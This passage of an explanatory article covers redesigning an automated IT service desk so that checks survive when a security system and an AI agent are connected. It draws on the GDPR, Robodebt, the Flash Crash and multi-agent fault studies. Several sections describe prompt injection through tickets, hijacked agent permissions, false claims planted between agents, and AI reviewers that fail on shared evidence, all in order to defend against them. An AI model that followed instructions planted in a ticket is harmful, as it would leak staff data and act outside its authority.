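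The effects differ in seriousness. OQ didn't get a loan, while Jordan might miss a morning's email. The judgment sets no threshold for smaller harms, but a lockout that costs Jordan a week's pay is probably significant enough for Article 22, and one that somebody quickly reverses probably isn't.

The GDPR's general duties apply in both cases because the systems process Jordan's personal data. Under Article 5, the data must be accurate, and the organisation must be able to show that it complies. An employer that locked out James Lee because of a bad rule for usernames would have trouble meeting the accuracy requirement, and one that couldn't connect its two logs might have trouble showing that it complied.

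The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the output, override it and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the fields listed in the act's Annex III, which include employment, credit and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date have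 to comply only if their design later changes significantly, though public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Most service-desk automation will probably never be high-risk. Under the 2026 regulation, AI used only for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or automation doesn't perform a safety function, even at a power company, where it might otherwise count as critical infrastructure. Service-desk software is more likely to be high-risk under the employment rules, if it also evaluates how staff behave.

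| What the software does | GDPR Article 5 | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14, once it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets Jordan's password on request | Yes | No | No |
| Disables the account for an hour after an alert | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Keeps Jordan locked out, at the cost of a week's pay | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Uses alerts to decide whether to dismiss Jordan | Yes | Yes, unless a person really decides | Yes, if the provider intended this use |

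Article 22 applies to any automated processing, including a fixed playbook written by hand, while the AI Act applies only to AI. The difference matters for systems like Robodebt, which "was not technically an AI system", according to a lawyer quoted by IDM.

### What Australia's Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into Robodebt found that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. Its 2023 report recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the body would audit fairness, bias and ease of use as well as the technology. The commission also recommended that departments tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, and publish the rules and algorithms for independent experts to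 examine.

The Commission also saw a serious question over whether the tax office had lawfully given the welfare department its matched data, and recommended that the government seek legal advice on the exchanges still running between the two agencies. It wanted both agencies to document every step of their joint data-matching, which is the government equivalent of the records in Jordan's case.

The Australian government accepted the recommendations, in full or in principle, in November 2023, and a year later it consulted the public on a legal framework for automated decisions. Parliament also amended the Privacy Act in 2024 so that, from 10 December 2026, organisations the act covers must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they automate using personal information. These descriptions don't give people the reasons for a particular decision. The Commission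 had pointed to a New Zealand law that entitles people to a written statement of the facts and reasons behind a government decision about them.

The recommendations concern government agencies, so a private company's service desk has no duty to follow them. The recommendation to publish rules would also be harder to apply to an agent than to Robodebt. Robodebt's rule for averaging income fits in a sentence, and an expert who read it could have found the error quickly. A language model has no such rules to publish, so an outside expert would have to test its behavior and examine records of its actions.

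## How can two systems be connected without losing the checks?

An organisation can connect two systems without losing the checks if it builds a separate replacement for each of the five jobs that a person did at the handoff. Software can do some of these jobs better than a busy administrator. It can compare every username with the staff directory and stop after a set number of lockouts. Filtering out false alarms usually requires evidence from outside the ticket, and accountability still requires a named person.

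### Checking values as well as fields

An ordinary validator accepts "jlee" because the field requires a username and "jlee" is one. The check is better if the security system also sends Jordan Lee's employee number. The service desk's software can then look up the payroll account for that number, "jlee2", and refuse the ticket because the usernames don't match. A short fixed rule can do this without a language model.

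Rules can also cover combinations of values. A ticket marked Closed shouldn't restore anybody's access if it has no verdict, or if its verdict is Duplicate and the original incident is still open.

When the rules can't settle what a message means, the software should refuse it instead of guessing. Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend this in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). By default, an uncertain agent should stop and pass the case to a person.

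If the software refuses 5% of 10,000 alerts a day and an administrator spends five minutes on each refusal, the company needs about 42 hours of work a day, or just over five eight-hour shifts. There will be strong pressure to loosen the rules, but it is usually better to find and fix the field mapping that causes most of the refusals.

Value checks also can't detect a plausible but false claim. If the detection rule wrongly flagged Jordan's privacy software as a thief, every value in the ticket could be correct and the conclusion still wrong.

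### Fetching the evidence again

Zhou and colleagues, who deliberately damaged messages between agents, also tested two protections for the agents in a study with 1,098 runs. The first resent missing messages and discarded duplicates. The second checked whether the evidence in a message was complete and consistent, and fetched the information again if it wasn't.

Without protection, 106 runs failed. Resending messages and discarding duplicates fixed 72 of them, and checking the evidence fixed the other 34, with no overlap. Resending did little for messages with the wrong contents, and checking evidence did little for messages that never arrived. With both protections on, the agents succeeded in every run under all five faults tested.

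Those faults left a good copy of the information somewhere. In a further test, the researchers let the fault spread to more of the routes by which evidence could reach the deciding agent. They ran each combination 18 times.

| Where the fault struck | One route: successes without and with protection | Two routes: successes without and with protection |
|---|---|---|
| First delivery of the evidence | 0 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
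| First delivery and any repeat delivery | 0 and 0 | 18 and 18 |
| Every route | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Neither protection could help once the fault reached every route. The check could still reject bad evidence, but the agents had no source of good evidence. Sending another copy of a corrupted message only repeats the error. At the service desk, the way to correct "jlee" would be to check the staff directory rather than reread the ticket.

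Monitoring only final outcomes can miss mistakes made along the way. In one set of tests, teams with two routes finished every task correctly without protection, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence before the task was finished. With the evidence check on, this no longer happened.

Zhou and colleagues compared fetching evidence again only after a failed check with fetching it again every time. When nothing was wrong, the selective version made two fewer web requests per run, about 11 instead of 13 with one route (a 15.4% cut) and about 13 instead of 15 with two (13.3%). The number of calls to the language model didn't change.

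Protection can't make agents better at the task itself. On the discussion-forum tasks with altered content, it raised the success rate from 33.3% to 77.8%, the same rate the agents achieved when no message was damaged.

### Blocking false claims between agents

Xie and colleagues placed a filter between agents to catch false claims in messages that arrive intact. The filter keeps a record of confirmed claims and lets through any claim that follows from them. If a claim contradicts the record, the filter returns the message to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed rewrites, it drops the claim so the work doesn't stall.

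Most of the difficulty comes from claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The fastest setting forwards them labeled as uncertain. The middle setting investigates only those from agents that many others depend on, and the strict setting investigates them all, using a knowledge base and a language model.

The table shows averages for three of the agent frameworks. It includes two rival protections: AGrail, which checks whole messages, and a control-flow guard, which checks whether one agent may pass work to another. The last two columns give the average cost per run that ended in a usable result without the false claim.

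| Protection | Final result free of the false claim | Usable and free of it | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter, fastest | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, middle | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

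The two rivals often kept the false claim out by preventing the team from finishing anything usable. That kind of protection is little use to a service desk, which needs the agent to complete its work.

The 89% also needs some care, because a third of the attacks behind it were plain false claims, which agents mostly ignored even without the filter. For claims disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix, the three settings averaged 86%, 90% and 93%. In the worst case, the fastest setting on LangGraph against false company policy, the filter protected only 58.3% of runs. Moving from the fastest setting to the strict one gained five points but used 2.7 times as many tokens, which would be hard to justify for password resets but might be worthwhile for payroll.

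Detecting false claims without blocking them barely helped. When the researchers removed the filter's power to block or return messages, 3.1% of runs ended free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no filter. Those runs still used almost five times as many tokens as runs with no filter. A company that sends warnings to a log nobody reads is likewise paying for detection without acting on it.

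The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, for tasks with known answers. A service desk has a reliable record of who owns which username, but probably no record of whether Jordan was using Tor on a train this morning, so the filter would help more with wrong names than with false alarms.

### Can a second AI be the reviewer?

A second AI catches more of the first one's mistakes when it has different evidence than when it reads the same ticket. Suppose the service desk's agent is about to take 100 wrong actions, and a reviewing model catches 90% of wrong actions in its tests. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, ten wrong actions get through. But suppose 80 of the 100 come from a field mapping that supplies the wrong username. The reviewer gets the same wrong username, so it approves all 80. It catches 18 of the other 20, so 82 get through.

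Self-review is the extreme case, because the same model does the work and reviews it, using the same evidence. In Xie and colleagues' tests, self-review kept disguised claims out of the final result in only about 6% of runs.

Using a model from another company should reduce mistakes caused by the model, but not those caused by the evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that swapping the model fixed few failed runs, and Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents look things up helped much more than adding agents to a debate. The easiest way to improve an AI reviewer is therefore probably to give it the original incident, the staff directory and the travel calendar.

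Prompt injection is another shared weakness. If the ticket contains a stranger's instructions, a reviewer that reads the ticket may follow them too. The company could show the reviewer only the proposed action and facts from its own records. But then the reviewer can't judge whether the ticket justified the action, so this protects better against theft than against misunderstanding.

AI reviewers still have an advantage over people on repetitive work. Anthropic's automatic check blocked many more dangerous commands than paid testers refused, and it costs little to run on every action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. They warn that one compromised agent can exploit the trust and voting arrangements between agents. Someone therefore has to check where each agent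 got its information, as well as count the votes.

### Limiting what each agent may do

A company can protect its authority by splitting the work between an agent that reads and software that acts. The cyber agencies suggest separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. At the service desk, the reading agent would see the ticket's text but be unable to change anything. It would fill in a short form with an employee number, a case number and one action from a fixed list. A second program would carry out the action after receiving only the form.

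A stranger's ticket might tell the reading agent to email the salary list to an outside address, but the form has no field for that request. The stranger could still trick the agent into filling in the form wrongly, for example by naming the finance director. So the second program must check whether this sender may request this action for this account, and the more serious write actions also need approval.

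The agents also need to be in separate teams. Under ServiceNow's default settings, an agent that summarises tickets could recruit one that edits records. An administrator who separates the two has to check the settings again whenever somebody publishes a new agent.

Permissions should also be limited in time. The agencies describe a hypothetical company whose agent sorts support tickets and looks up account details. The company checks the agent's permissions only at startup. An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on, uses the old permissions to reach account-management functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking permission for every request and issuing credentials for powerful actions only when an agent needs them.

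Short-lived credentials also reduce the need to choose between an agent with broad privileges and one that can't help a locked-out employee. After checking Jordan's identity, the agent could unlock Jordan's account with a credential that works on that account alone for one minute, so it couldn't open anyone else's.

An agent that can choose from only five actions is less flexible. It can't solve a problem that needs a sixth, and solving unforeseen problems was one reason to buy an agent instead of writing a playbook.

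### Limiting the pace

A rate limit is the simplest replacement for the human bottleneck. Suppose the service desk's agent can disable at most five accounts an hour. When the faulty update flags 400 employees, only five of them, instead of 360, have lost access when the first complaint comes in.

The same limit would help a thief who had stolen 50 passwords, since 45 of the accounts would stay open for the first hour. The system should therefore alert a person as soon as it reaches the limit. Milder protections, such as asking users to sign in again, can have their own, much higher limit.

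Staged release limits the damage from a change in the software. A company that handles 10,000 alerts a day might send 1% of them, or 100 a day, through a new field mapping before using it for the rest. If the mapping gets one alert in 200 wrong, there is about a 61% chance that it makes no errors on the first day and about a 3% chance that it makes none in the first week. A one-day trial would therefore prove very little, and a week-long trial works only if somebody checks all 700 results. A trial also doesn't help much if nobody acts on what it reveals, as happened with Robodebt.

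### The five-second pause

The best-known automatic stop worked during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Staff from two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, released their findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary.

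At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-Mini follows an index of 500 large US companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

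The program's rule created a feedback loop. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, told regulators that a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second had triggered the halt. Selling pressure eased during the halt and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

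A five-second halt is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong, and nobody corrected the selling program. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly.

The pause worked because the market contained people and programs willing to buy once they had a moment to respond. A service desk has no equivalent group, so if its agent pauses for five seconds after disabling 20 accounts, the other 380 tickets will still be wrong. An automatic stop there has to last until somebody has found the cause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought even the market's five-second pause, which had worked well, might be too short after major news.

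Longer pauses with people involved had mixed results that afternoon. Many firms' trading systems stopped automatically so that staff could assess the situation. Staff had to consider whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms returned to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could follow only some of the shares. A significant number of firms withdrew completely.

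But sell orders kept arriving, and there were no real buyers for some of them. The only offers left were at placeholder prices that nobody expected to use, so a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from where they had started. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, once people had checked their data and systems. The exchanges cancelled the extreme trades after the market closed.

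Each firm had a good reason to pause, but the buyers stopped while the sellers continued. A service desk could make the same mistake if its automatic stop prevented the agent from disabling accounts but let it restore them. A thief could then get back in while the administrators were still investigating, so the stop should cover both actions.

### Stopping messages that go round in circles

Three small additions to each message can prevent most loops. The first is an origin label, which records where information started. If the service desk sent back "compromised account, access removed", the note would carry the number of the security system's own incident, 7731. The security system could then file the note as an update instead of counting it as a second source.

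The second addition is a hop count, which goes up by one each time an automatic system passes the message on. When the count reaches a set limit, the next system stops and alerts a person. The limit matters most when each message causes several others. If every message causes two more, a limit of three hops allows 14 messages and a limit of ten allows 2,046. A hop limit ends the process even when the systems spread a false claim faster than they correct it, though it doesn't correct the error. Some legitimate work needs many steps, so a very low limit would interrupt that too.

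The third is a key for recognising duplicates. In Zhou and colleagues' study, every run with duplicated messages failed without protection, but all succeeded once the software discarded the repeats. Ordinary code should make the key from the incident number and the action, not from the agent's wording. Without the incident number, the key would be only "disable jlee2", and if the thief returned next month, the software would discard the new command as a duplicate.

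All three work only if both systems preserve the additions. A company that connects to an outside supplier should test this before relying on it, for example by sending a message that has already reached its limit and checking that the supplier's system stops.

### What governments advise

The six cyber agencies' document is advice, not law. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, dates its release to 1 May. Besides the measures above, the agencies recommend the following for connected agents:

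- Both sides of a connection should prove their identity, and each message should allow the receiver to check that it is recent and unaltered.
- The organisation should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and a person should approve high-impact actions in advance.
- Designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. The agent should not.
- Agents should be unable to edit their logs, and a person should review any request to delete one.

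The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that disables payroll clerks' accounts, although elsewhere in the document they explain how to approve high-stakes actions. One way to satisfy both is to let the agent gather evidence and propose the lockout, and leave the lockout to a person. The agencies suggest looking for simpler solutions first, including eliminating a low-value process.

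Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is more relaxed about autonomy. In the January version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. The framework describes four levels of involvement, from a person who approves every step to one who only audits the results afterwards. It calls for human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also calls for regular audits of whether the approvals still work, which is unusual, and useful because people readily approve by habit.

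IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework for agentic AI in May. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes one of the framework's examples. The automation company Dayos built an agent that receives every internal IT request and either resolves it or passes it to a person, based on tiered levels of risk.

### The payroll clerk's login, redesigned

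The redesigned service desk also sorts actions into tiers, based on whether the company can undo them and how much harm they would do in the meantime.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up Jordan's travel dates and add a note | Yes | Very little | None |
| End the session and require a fresh sign-in with a code from Jordan's phone | Yes, in a minute | A short interruption | Later sampling |
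| Block changes to Jordan's bank details for a day | Yes | A delayed change | Later sampling |
| Disable the account | Yes, but not the lost work | Late wages for hundreds of people | Prior approval |
| Restore access | Not if a thief has copied data | Stolen salary records | Prior approval, after speaking to Jordan |
| Delete the account or its logs | Perhaps not | Lost records and evidence | The agent has no tool for this |
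| Change the field mapping | Yes, but not its past effects | The same mistake in many tickets | Prior approval and staged release |

The change in the second row is the most useful. The original design could only lock Jordan out or leave a possible thief alone. Requiring a fresh sign-in stops a thief who has only the password, and takes Jordan about a minute.

If a fresh sign-in prevents 90% of the damage, a thief would do £200 of damage an hour instead of £2,000. The 90% is invented, as are the figures from the earlier calculation. Where 10% of tickets involve a thief and a good administrator reviews them, the longest worthwhile wait before disabling an account rises from 42 minutes to almost seven hours. Where half the tickets involve a thief, it rises from 4.5 minutes to 45. If nobody is on duty to answer within that time, disabling the account first would still cost less.

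Reviewing the fresh sign-in itself in advance would be a waste. If an unnecessary sign-in costs the company £5 of Jordan's time and a review also costs £5, the review can't save money, even if it causes no delay.

Suppose the Tor login happens again. The security system sends incident 7731 with Jordan's employee number, the low confidence rating and an origin label. Software looks up the number and finds Jordan's account, "jlee2", so James Lee in the warehouse keeps his access. The agent ends the suspicious session, requires a fresh sign-in and asks an administrator whether to disable the account. The administrator sees the confidence rating and Jordan's travel dates, and calls Jordan. If nobody answers, the restrictions stay in place and the agent doesn't treat the silence as proof of a theft. When an analyst closes the second incident as a duplicate, nothing changes, because the first is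 still open.

If 1% of the 10,000 daily alerts reach an administrator, and each takes 15 minutes including the phone call, the work takes 25 hours a day, or just over three shifts. Giving every alert the same attention would take 313 shifts.

The right sample size for later checks depends on how common mistakes are and how long each check takes. If 2% of the fresh sign-ins are mistakes, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. At 15 minutes each, checking them takes 37.5 hours, about one person's working week. If only one in 1,000 is a mistake, the same sample has a 14% chance of including one. Sampling therefore suits actions where a rare mistake does little harm, but it is a poor substitute for approval where a single mistake could stop payroll.

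The design still has gaps. A thief who has both Jordan's phone and password can pass the fresh sign-in, and if the staff directory is wrong, the software will restrict the wrong person. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the connection and have the authority to switch it off without consulting others. The message that tells Jordan about the restrictions should give that person's name and a phone number Jordan can call while signed out.
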